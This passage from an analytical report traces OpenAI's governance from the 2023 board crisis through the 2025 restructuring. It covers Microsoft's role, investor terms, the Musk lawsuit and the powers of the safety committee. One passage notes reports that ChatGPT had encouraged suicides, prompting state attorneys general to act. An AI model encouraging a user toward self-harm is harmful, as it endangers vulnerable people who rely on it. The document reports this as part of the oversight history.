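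| Threats to hire the staff | The investor offers jobs to employees who leave, as Microsoft did during OpenAI's crisis | The board keeps its formal authority but may have nobody left to direct |

Companies can partly protect themselves against the last of these. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, the terms of about 70% of the investments temporarily barred founders from joining a competitor after leaving, and 41% required them to forfeit shares if they left early. But venture investors negotiated these terms to keep founders from leaving, not to protect a board against investors. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so AI companies there have little legal power to stop staff from moving to a rival together.

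Funders could use the same tools to strengthen safety. Loan agreements often require a company to maintain its equipment and obey the law, so a lender to an AI company could also require an outside evaluation before each major release. If the company skipped the evaluation, the lender could demand its money back. But lenders almost always waive breaches in return for better terms, and a lender worried mainly about repayment might accept a higher interest rate instead of the evaluation.

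## The OpenAI board crisis of 2023 and the investors' terms that followed

Investors at Uber and WeWork used their money to force out a chief executive, whereas OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, helped to bring one back in November 2023. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman, and investors had no right to appoint or remove its members. Over the next two years, OpenAI rewrote its ownership terms. Critics often argue that investors had seen what an independent board could do to them and used the new terms to prevent it from happening again. There is good evidence that Microsoft helped Altman return, but it is much harder to establish that the crisis caused the later changes, because OpenAI also needed huge amounts of money and its managers had their own reasons for wanting a new structure.

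### A nonprofit board over a capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that advanced AI would take billions of dollars of computing power, so they created a company that could accept investment, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn returns up to a limit, set at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. If a first investor's $10 million stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

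The nonprofit's board controlled the company on unusually strict terms. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The directors chose their own successors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out.

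Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, as The Fletcher School notes. Its licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board alone decided when the company had reached AGI. Altman presented the structure as a safeguard against himself, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

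The directors had formal authority and little financial reason to give way, but they had other weaknesses that an observer could have identified before the crisis. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and much of Microsoft's investment came as computing power rather than cash. OpenAI's staff could also leave whenever they liked. But Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, so it had good reason to want the company intact. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that it had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, according to GeekWire.

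The board had also shrunk from nine directors to six, because three left during 2023 and nobody replaced them. A majority now took four votes instead of five. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the six, had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said in a deposition that he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

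### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, four directors signed the decision to dismiss Altman, according to The Verge Today (2026). They were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They announced it the next day. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours.

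The directors had told almost nobody beforehand. Nadella testified that he had no warning and thought a director should have called OpenAI's largest investor first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Secrecy gave opponents no time to prepare, but it also meant the directors had not secured support from investors or staff.

Nadella feared that employees would follow Altman out, perhaps to Google or to a new company. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff. Altman had decided to take the offer by Sunday evening, he wrote in a post that Microsoft published in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports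 that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

That sum mattered because much of the staff's pay came as shares that they could rarely sell. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value in a sale earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the purchase in doubt. Employees who quit in protest would normally have risked losing that money, which would have made their threat to leave less believable. Microsoft's $29 billion was about a third of OpenAI's valuation, enough to replace much of what they might lose.

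On Monday, staff published a letter demanding that the directors resign and threatening to move to Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote.

Employees had an obvious financial motive to sign the letter, but some had other reasons too. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in a later lawsuit that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety (reported by Sarkari Forms). A signature therefore did not always mean that the employee trusted Altman or thought the board had been wrong to dismiss him.

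The directors still had full legal control and tried to use it. They replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. They also asked Anthropic about a merger, but none took place. But they could not make people work for OpenAI or stop Microsoft from hiring them. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to employ everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider. If most of OpenAI's people were going to build the same technology inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no say, keeping Altman out would achieve very little.

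The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director.

The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and Altman had to face an internal investigation (Fortune, 2023). The directors' formal authority still gave them some leverage because Altman's side legally needed their agreement to appoint a new board.

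The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* credits Altman's reinstatement to both Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce. This seems right, since Microsoft needed staff who were willing to move and the staff needed somewhere to go. Nadella denied demanding that the board take Altman back, but Microsoft's credible offer to hire everyone put the directors under the same pressure as a demand would have.

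### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The people involved have given four main accounts of the dismissal. All of them had reasons to leave things out.

In its announcement of 17 November, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples, and detailed accusations might have led to a lawsuit or exposed the people who had brought the complaints. One of these people was Murati, whom the same announcement praised as exceptionally qualified to take over. She had supplied Sutskever with much of the material for a 52-page memo to the board, but this emerged only later, so employees were trying to decide whom to believe without knowing about the complaints or her part in them.

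The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted because of worries about how safe or secure the products were or how fast OpenAI was developing them. Nor had they acted because of the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

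WilmerHale also criticised the directors for removing Altman quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond to their concerns. That finding is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" the directors had described, even though WilmerHale concluded that their statement accurately recounted their decision and reasons.

The new directors had reasons to keep the summary short. Taylor and Summers ran the committee that hired WilmerHale, and they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, had sued OpenAI a week before the summary came out, and the press had just reported that the SEC was looking into whether OpenAI had misled investors. A finding that cleared OpenAI's statements to investors therefore helped the company. The finding may still be true, but outsiders have seen only the committee's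 summary, so they cannot check the evidence or learn which examples of Altman's conduct WilmerHale considered.

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley gave their side publicly. Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by citing WilmerHale's findings. Toner and McCauley had lost a public fight, and their reputations depended on having had good reasons to start it. They had little incentive to dwell on their own planning, which even sympathetic observers thought was poor.

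The fourth account comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that Altman had shown a pattern of deceit, resistance to the board's oversight and manipulation of its processes, and that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had added to the directors' own. Murati said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. According to Quartz (2026), Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little explanation beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming.

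These witnesses spoke under oath and lawyers could challenge them, which makes their testimony more valuable than a press release. But they were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and several had a stake in the result. Altman, Brockman and Microsoft were defendants. Murati and Sutskever had since founded their own AI companies. Nadella, who guessed that "jealousy" or miscommunication might have caused the dismissal, was defending Microsoft against a claim that it had helped OpenAI betray its mission.

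In all four accounts, the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them, but the accounts differ on whether he deserved this. None describes directors trying to stop the release of a particular dangerous model, so the crisis is not an example of investors overruling a safety veto. But the loss of trust was partly a safety problem, because a board of part-time outsiders learns about risks mostly from management. If Toner's claim about the safety processes is accurate, the board was failing the test of information. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with that, since directors can doubt what they are told without worrying about any one product.

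### What Microsoft got from the settlement

During the crisis, Nadella signalled that Microsoft wanted a bigger role in OpenAI's governance, complaining that "surprises are bad". He left open whether this would mean board seats (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). If investors used the crisis to take control, they most likely did so then, when the board was at its weakest.

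On 29 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a board observer, a non-voting representative who could attend meetings and see confidential information. The role would have protected Microsoft against another surprise but would not have let it stop a decision. Microsoft gave up the role in July 2024, while competition regulators in the United States and Europe were examining its relationship with OpenAI. Apple had reportedly been about to get a similar role but did not take it up. Meyer (2024) welcomed the outcome in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s board meetings*.

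Microsoft also had informal influence over who joined the board. Its executives discussed possible directors with Altman by text that November. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024.

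Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Desmond-Hellmann was a plausible candidate even without Microsoft's support, so one successful suggestion is weak evidence that Microsoft had control. Altman's part in the conversation is more worrying for the board's independence, because he was discussing with OpenAI's largest investor who should oversee him only days after directors had dismissed him for a lack of candour.

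### Funding that depended on a new structure

Investors obtained stronger terms later, when OpenAI needed much more money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without limits on profit, reportedly within two years. In March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, which could reportedly shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* counts $26.6 billion at risk across the two rounds.

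These were conversion deadlines. A board that refused to restructure would have had to find billions of dollars to replace the lost funding.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, were examining the restructuring, and either could have tried to block it. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

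Obsolete described the investors' reported condition as shedding the nonprofit's control by a deadline. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, yet SoftBank still provided the full amount. Either the condition had required only ordinary shares without profit limits, or investors dropped the demand to end the nonprofit's control when public officials stood in the way. In both cases, they made their money depend on uncapped profits but were willing to accept the nonprofit's control.

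Under the deal, the nonprofit gets more if OpenAI does moderately well, but it gave up a claim that could have been worth far more if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped. Suppose the old limits would have allowed investors and staff a combined $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually earned its owners $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old structure, but its 26% stake would give it $1.3 trillion. If OpenAI earned only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure and would now get $260 billion. The real limits varied by investor, and new share issues will dilute the 26%. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

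### Microsoft's terms of October 2025

Microsoft also had to agree to the restructuring, because its existing contracts gave it extensive rights over OpenAI's work and limited how OpenAI could raise money. The negotiations took almost a year and finished in October 2025, when Fortune reported the main terms.

| | In 2023 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board | No seat | No seat; the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
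| Profit | Limited | About 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion, with no limit |
| Use of OpenAI's models | Excluded AGI | Until 2032, including AGI |
| Use of confidential research methods | Excluded AGI | Until 2030 or AGI, whichever comes first |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | An independent panel of experts must verify it |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft was the exclusive provider | No exclusivity, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services |

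Microsoft's largest gain was on profit, since its return had no limit from October 2025. In a January 2023 memo that lawyers showed Nadella at the trial, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. According to a footnote, that figure would grow by 20% a year from 2025, which would bring it to about $191 billion after four years.

Microsoft also gave up its exclusive cloud rights and any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware. In 2026 the two companies changed the contract again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were now capped at $38 billion. These changes suggest that Microsoft was not increasing its control over OpenAI.

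The exception is the AGI panel. OpenAI's directors could once declare AGI themselves and keep the resulting technology from Microsoft. Now an outside panel has to verify the declaration, and even if the panel does so, Microsoft can use the models until 2032. This change took away some of the board's formal authority over the most powerful systems OpenAI might build. The board had never used the power, and a declaration made during a dispute would probably have ended up in court. But it was one of the few ways the nonprofit could have kept such a system from its largest investor.

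### Capital, staff and management

OpenAI's need for capital explains much of this without the crisis. The company had already changed its structure to raise money in 2019, four years before the directors dismissed Altman. Smith's memo, written ten months before the crisis, allowed for Microsoft's return to start growing by 20% a year from 2025, so investors were already obtaining looser limits. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, supported this explanation at the trial. Asked whether OpenAI could have built powerful AI without a lot of capital, he compared the difference to the one between "an ant and a cat".

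Campbell accepted that commercial AI products need vast computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI needed the capital because it chose to compete at the frontier, and a nonprofit board could in principle have decided otherwise.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Management's own aims explain that part of the plan better than the need for capital does, since OpenAI later raised the money without it. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described separating the company from the nonprofit as Altman's goal and said the revised plan got him only partway there. Altman had an obvious personal reason to want the separation, because the nonprofit's board had once dismissed him, but he could also have sincerely believed that the old structure was unstable.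 Law professors Fan and Nguyen attribute the friction on the board to the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company.

Employees also had reason to favor a conventional company structure, since their shares were subject to profit limits too and a conventional company could more easily let them sell. But employees did not all want the same thing. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit and argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

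The crisis probably mattered most because it removed directors who had been willing to put OpenAI's value at risk. Three of the four were gone by the time investors set their deadlines, and successors chosen in a deal with Altman's side decided whether to accept those deadlines. This could have made refusal less likely even if nobody had planned to reshape control. The old directors might have agreed anyway, because all four were on the board when OpenAI made its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023.

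Microsoft and the staff showed in November 2023 that OpenAI's board could not uphold its most important decision, and investors later used the company's need for money to remove the limits on their profits. This account is much more plausible than the stronger claim that investors used the crisis to take control of OpenAI, which does not fit the evidence. Investors gained an observer who stayed for less than eight months, and the nonprofit still appoints the board. The nonprofit's control survived in 2025 largely because two attorneys general also had leverage over OpenAI.

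### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit might have settled whether OpenAI was allowed to change in this way. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for its stated purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had breached that duty and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted Altman removed from the board and up to $150 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control the company.

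The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft also failed.

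The legal ground was the statute of limitations, the deadline for suing. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft that November. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that the alleged harm happened before 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. Each date is two or three years before he brought the claim. The jury accepted the argument.

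The verdict form covered only timing, so the jurors never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had broken it, The Decoder (2026) reported. The verdict therefore does not establish that OpenAI's conduct was lawful. The trial also revealed less about the 2025 restructuring than about the 2023 crisis, because the judge barred most questions about the attorneys general and limited questions about the restructuring, which happened after Musk sued.

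The result shows a weakness in relying on donors to protect a charity's mission. OpenAI changed in stages, in 2019, 2023 and 2025, and a donor who tolerates the early changes may be too late to challenge the largest one. Protecting the mission therefore falls mostly to the attorneys general.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He complained, correctly, that nobody had ruled on the substance, but to win the appeal he would have to show that the court got the deadlines wrong. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thought such an appeal would rarely be possible, since the deadline is usually a clear rule (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*).

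## Changes to OpenAI's safety checks on paper, 2023 to 2025

While OpenAI's investors were negotiating for unlimited profits, its directors and two attorneys general changed the rules about who could stop a dangerous release. OpenAI created a safety committee and gave it more power, then proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company, and finally agreed to keep part of that control. The documents show which powers existed at each stage, but not how anyone used them.

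### The rules before the crisis

The nonprofit's board originally had authority over everything the company did, which Not For Private Gain calls "management-level" control. The directors could overrule managers on any subject, so they needed no special safety power to hold back a model. A simple majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive.

The rules did much less to help directors use this authority. OpenAI had not yet created its Safety and Security Committee, and no published rule specified which safety information managers should give the directors. Three of the six directors were also OpenAI executives.

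### The new board and the March 2024 package

In March 2024, OpenAI added three outside directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time and was the only executive among its seven members.

The board had become more independent by the usual definition, but it had lost OpenAI's chief scientist and a researcher on AI policy, and none of the three newcomers was an AI researcher. Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors tend to do worst at companies that are hard to understand, so this loss of expertise was a real drawback. Simo also stopped being independent when she later joined OpenAI to run its applications business.

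The board adopted four other reforms that month:

- new corporate governance guidelines
- a stronger conflict-of-interest policy
- an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors
- additional board committees, including one on OpenAI's mission and strategy

Romano's theory predicts ready-made remedies like these, and many public companies have had similar ones since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Still, some of them suited the crisis fairly well. Murati had passed complaints about Altman to Sutskever privately, and a hotline would have given her an official route. Better guidelines might have prevented some of the secrecy around Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that even Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting beforehand.

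But the March package gave nobody a new power to delay a model. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would read reports to the hotline. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy by September 2026.

### A committee that could delay a release

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's research on controlling highly capable AI, announced that they were leaving. The first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the committee was supposed to review. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices, but it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

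In September 2024, OpenAI turned its safety committee into what *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) calls an independent oversight committee, with Zico Kolter as chair. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had left the committee and that its powers now went beyond making recommendations. OpenAI (2025) later said the committee could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". The board had defined the committee's powers in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI has not published the resolution, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when the committee could act without the full board.

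The committee did not normally make the first decision about releasing a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for judging dangerous abilities, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker explains. The part-time committee can overrule this decision, but only if it learns about a problem in time.

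OpenAI's checks were probably stronger on paper in the autumn of 2024 than at any time before or since. The nonprofit still had general control of the company, and a committee that did not include the chief executive could delay a model's release.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

OpenAI proposed to give up most of this in December 2024. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* traces the plan to investors who had reportedly disliked the nonprofit's control since Altman's brief dismissal. If that is right, the crisis led to both the safety committee and a proposal that would have undermined it.

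The proposal called for a public benefit corporation to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and for the nonprofit to hire its own staff and support charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers over the company, and its safety committee would have had no obvious right to stop a release. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their oversight, since only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated benefit.

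The threat of a takeover, a different kind of pressure, gave OpenAI a reason to keep some control with the nonprofit. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile bid. That October OpenAI created similar rights through its Class N stock, which lets the nonprofit appoint the company's directors.

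Such rights can protect the people already in charge as well as a charitable mission. Not For Private Gain warns that if a majority of the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the arrangement will mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that month that nothing yet required the new company's directors to put the mission first, as the existing company's operating agreement did. Unless OpenAI wrote that priority into the new company's founding certificate, the nonprofit would control a company whose directors had a weaker duty to the mission than before.

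OpenAI came under more pressure before the negotiations ended. According to Obsolete, the attorneys general wrote to the board in September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" and said they would enforce OpenAI's duty to deploy AI safely.

### Who can appoint and remove directors

OpenAI settled with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware followed the next day. The most detailed terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which has 28 clauses.

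Clause 2 gives the nonprofit's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the nonprofit holds the Class N stock. It also gives the board the power to remove them, but without the word "sole". Under the company's certificate, shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the company's directors in any 12 months.

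Other shareholders would find it difficult at first to remove a director without the nonprofit's support. If every share carries one vote, the nonprofit holds 26% of the votes, and holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could nearly block a removal alone and could certainly block one with the nonprofit. If sales and new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake to 10%, a removal would need the support of only 74% of the other shares. The other shareholders still could not choose a replacement, but the threat of removal might discourage a director from angering them.

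Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control appointments through its Class N stock. However, selling the ordinary shares would make it easier for others to remove its appointees. The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N stock.

Clause 7 protects this arrangement by requiring the company to get the nonprofit's written consent before it amends its mission or governance guidelines, sells most of its business, or weakens the Class N stock.

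Bylaws adopted in October 2025 made it harder to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. Dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) reports the change based on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Schizer calculated that Altman could keep the job with the support of only two other directors on the board as it stood in spring 2026.

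The new threshold alone would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three directors who did not work for OpenAI voted to dismiss him. The threshold matters more when outside directors disagree. In principle, the nonprofit could break a deadlock by replacing the directors who supported Altman, but that would be slower and more public.

### Safety decisions and the mission

Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If delaying a model for two months would cost $2 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore it.

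The rule still does not require directors to be cautious. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and directors could sincerely argue that a delay would deprive people of a useful product or help a less careful competitor. A director whose real motive was revenue could make the same arguments. An attorney general who suspected this would have to prove the motive, which would be hard without unusually frank records.

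Clause 3 gives the mission some protection by keeping the version in the nonprofit's founding certificate and requiring the company to have the same mission. The *OpenAI Report Card* criticises OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, but that did not change the legal mission in the certificate.

Clause 4 requires the company to publish OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a careful rival that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomes this requirement but notes that the promise would need to be in the company's certificate to be legally binding.

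### What the committee can approve or halt

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, which no longer manages the company directly after the restructuring. Clause 9 therefore requires the two organisations to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

An approval right can be stronger than a power to object, because a slow or poorly informed committee delays a release that needs its approval but not one that can go ahead unless it objects. The word "effective" leaves some doubt about which power the committee has. Clause 9 also ties the committee's right to the company's practice before the restructuring, when the chief executive or a designated substitute normally made the release decision. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution behind it.

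Clause 11 is clearer. It lets the committee halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow, for example if a model passes every test but behaves in a worrying way that no test measures. This addresses a weakness of numerical limits that Silicon Valley Bank's failure exposed.

The settlement probably did more to preserve this power than to create it. Under clause 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority, and OpenAI had already described a power to delay releases months before the settlement. The settlement did turn OpenAI's promise to itself into a promise to a state official.

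Neither the memorandum nor the company's certificate defines "safety and security", although the mission-only rule and the approval right both depend on the phrase. Clause 8 counts all the committee's decisions as safety and security issues, which is circular because the committee's job is to oversee safety and security. The phrase must cover the release of a new model, but it is less clear whether the committee could stop OpenAI from starting a large training run, using an unreleased model internally, selling to an army or lobbying against a safety law.

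Clause 9 refers to "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee can at least review training. But clause 11, which gives the power to halt, mentions only releases. That could be a serious gap if the most capable models are dangerous before OpenAI releases them. BP's independent monitor had the same kind of gap, because the monitor's job did not cover offshore drilling.

### Information, staff and overlapping boards

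Clause 10 gives the committee chair the right to observe meetings of the company's board and its committees, and to receive any additional information on AI safety and security that the directors receive. It also bars the chair from being a director of the company. The clause should prevent managers from telling the board about a danger while keeping it from the chair. It does not help if managers keep the danger from the board as well, as they allegedly did at Blue Bell.

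Clause 13 could fill some of that gap. The company must provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, including access to unreleased research and AI models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this to have specialists run their own tests instead of relying on a briefing. However, the clause sets no minimum staff or budget, and specialists borrowed from the company would presumably want to return to their old jobs on good terms.

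The nonprofit and the company also have mostly the same directors. OpenAI presents this as a deliberate choice "to avoid fragmented governance". When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter served on both boards. Clause 14 required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, and Paul Christiano filled that place in September 2026.

Since this minimum is a fixed number, it protects less as the board grows. Two directors are 25% of a board of eight but 18% of a board of 11. The other directors must oversee themselves and their colleagues. Clause 21 requires them to take annual training in their separate duties, and the company's own compliance chief helps provide that training.

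Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete wrote that four of the original eight directors plausibly were not independent. Altman was an employee, and Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi each ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could benefit from its success. If Obsolete was right about all four, the board was one independent director short of the required majority.

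Ownership can also affect the nonprofit's independence. In 2023, the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the company's equity, plus the right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. Its new 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, based on a company value of $500 billion. If delaying a model reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion on paper, compared with about $100 million on a 2% stake.

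The nonprofit's warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises steeply, could make this conflict worse. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. A large stake also gives the nonprofit a reason to avoid an accident that would ruin the company, but not necessarily one that mainly harms other people.

### How much notice the attorneys general get

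Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, including a change in who controls the company, a new mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction at the nonprofit's expense.

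The committee's own powers have less protection. OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to them, but clause 11 sets no minimum period, so in this respect they are less protected than OpenAI's headquarters. OpenAI must provide material amendments to the committee's contract "promptly", which might mean after they take effect.

Notice only gives an attorney general time to object or sue. The agreement as a whole is harder to undo. It ends only if both sides consent in writing, and San Francisco's Superior Court can settle disputes about it. If OpenAI abolished the committee's power to halt a release, it would break the agreement even if it gave plenty of notice.

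### The three structures compared

The ratings below apply only to the rules as written. Documents cannot show whether a check has been used, so the row on record of use covers duties to report its use.

| Test | Before the crisis, 2023 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Strong: the nonprofit controlled every decision | Weak: a minority shareholder's rights | Medium: it can halt releases and appoint directors, but does not manage the company |
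| Information | Medium: directors could ask for information, with no specific safety rules | Weak: no special access promised | Strong: the chair attends board meetings and the nonprofit can demand access to models and research |
| Independence | Medium: mission first and most directors without a stake, but half were executives | Weak: a separate nonprofit with no power over the company | Medium: only the mission counts on safety, but the boards overlap and the nonprofit has a large stake |
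| Staff and money | Weak: nothing set aside for a safety committee | Weak: staff for charitable work only | Medium: a right to the company's staff and resources, with no minimum |
| Duty to report on use | Weak: no specific public reporting | Weak: none promised | Medium: yearly public reports on the mission and regular meetings with the attorney general, but no duty to publish the committee's decisions |
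| Resistance to repeal | Medium: charity law protected the mission, but the board could change many rules itself | Weak: little outside oversight | Medium to strong: a binding agreement and advance notice, but no general veto for the attorneys general |

### Was the mission protected?

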